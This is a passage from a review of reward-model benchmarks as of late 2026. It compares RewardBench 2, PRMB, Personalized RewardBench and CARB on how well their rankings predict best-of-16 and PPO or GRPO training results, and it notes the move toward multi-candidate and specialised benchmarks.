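The subject of a benchmark affected the ranking of the scalar models far more than the format did. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, came eighth of the nine on both pairs and lists. A reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came first on both, though it scored 72.8% on RewardBench 2.

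To check PRMB against practical use, Zhou, Chen and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 16 replies from each of four small language models. PRMB's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Judging from the published p-values, only nine reward models took part, so two models next to each other in a ranking could account for the whole difference by swapping places. Quality was also measured crudely, by how similar a reply's wording and meaning were to the counsellor's, so a good reply that took a different approach would score poorly.

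*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still uses pairs. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the second kind scored slightly lower. On the user's points, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

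No reward model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas, so a pair test can still be hard in 2026. But this one was hard for an unusual reason, which is that the reward models in the main test saw neither the user's history nor the list of points and had to guess what the user wanted. Given the list, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time.

Ma, Gao and colleagues say that their benchmark strongly predicts results in use. They checked this with six reward models, and the Spearman correlations between benchmark scores and those results were 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Both are well below the roughly 0.89 needed for significance at the 5% level with six models. The least accurate model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, averaged 54% on the benchmark but gave the second-best results with both methods. Two of the PPO policies performed worse than the untrained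 one.

The paper puts more weight on NDCG, which favours the top of a ranking and was 0.92 and 0.93. Most of that high score comes from the benchmark ranking the best reward model first, because the top place accounts for two-thirds of the maximum in the version used here. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models.

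CARB, the cultural benchmark from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, has the strongest evidence from training. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, with four answers to each prompt. Language models wrote the right answers using a matching cultural reference and the wrong ones using a reference that did not match. The paper compares CARB scores with best-of-16 results for 20 reward models and with GRPO results for 17.

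CARB predicted the results of GRPO far better than M-RewardBench did. The relationship was strong even though the 17 reward models had various base models, so the base-model mismatch that spoiled the PPO results of Malik and colleagues did not prevent it. But CARB's advantage can't be credited to its use of four candidates instead of pairs, because the two benchmarks also cover different subjects.

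| Benchmark | Answers per item | Reward models in best-of-16 check | Reward models in training check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 113 | 17 (PPO) | Correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16; only bad models stood out in PPO |
| CARB | 4 | 20 | 17 (GRPO) | Strong correlation in both |
| PRMB | 2 and 5 | 9 | none | Rank correlation of 0.70 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2 | 6 | 6 (PPO) | Rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 |

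The two benchmarks with four answers per prompt have the better record in this table, but they also used more reward models and tested different subjects. None of the four checks compared two formats on the same answers, so none can show how much the extra candidates helped.

Benchmarks for images and video are also moving from pairs to several candidates. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces one in which people ranked eight answers to each question about an image, because earlier tests of this kind offered only pairs. A complete ranking of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so the same labels can be used for both formats. This would allow a direct comparison of the formats if someone also optimised policies with the reward models.

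### The leaderboard in late 2026

RewardBench 2 is still in use, and the best models can still improve on it. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists results for 188 models on 1,824 of the benchmark's items and does not class it as saturated.

The hardest domain has become easier, though. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents a judge that scores answers against learned criteria and reports that it reached 81.9% on precise instruction following, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. On safety, Skywork scored 96.7% and the judge 72.4%. An average over six domains hides differences this large, so a developer who needs one of these abilities should look at the separate scores.

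Pair tests are still used. In September, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reported results on five benchmarks that include both formats. In October, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) used the first RewardBench alongside the second. The best model in its comparison scored 95.3% on the chat section of the first, while the highest score on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2 was 55.0%.

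No general successor seems to have appeared, but specialised tests now use the RewardBench name. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on answers that mix text and images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), from November, covers long research reports.
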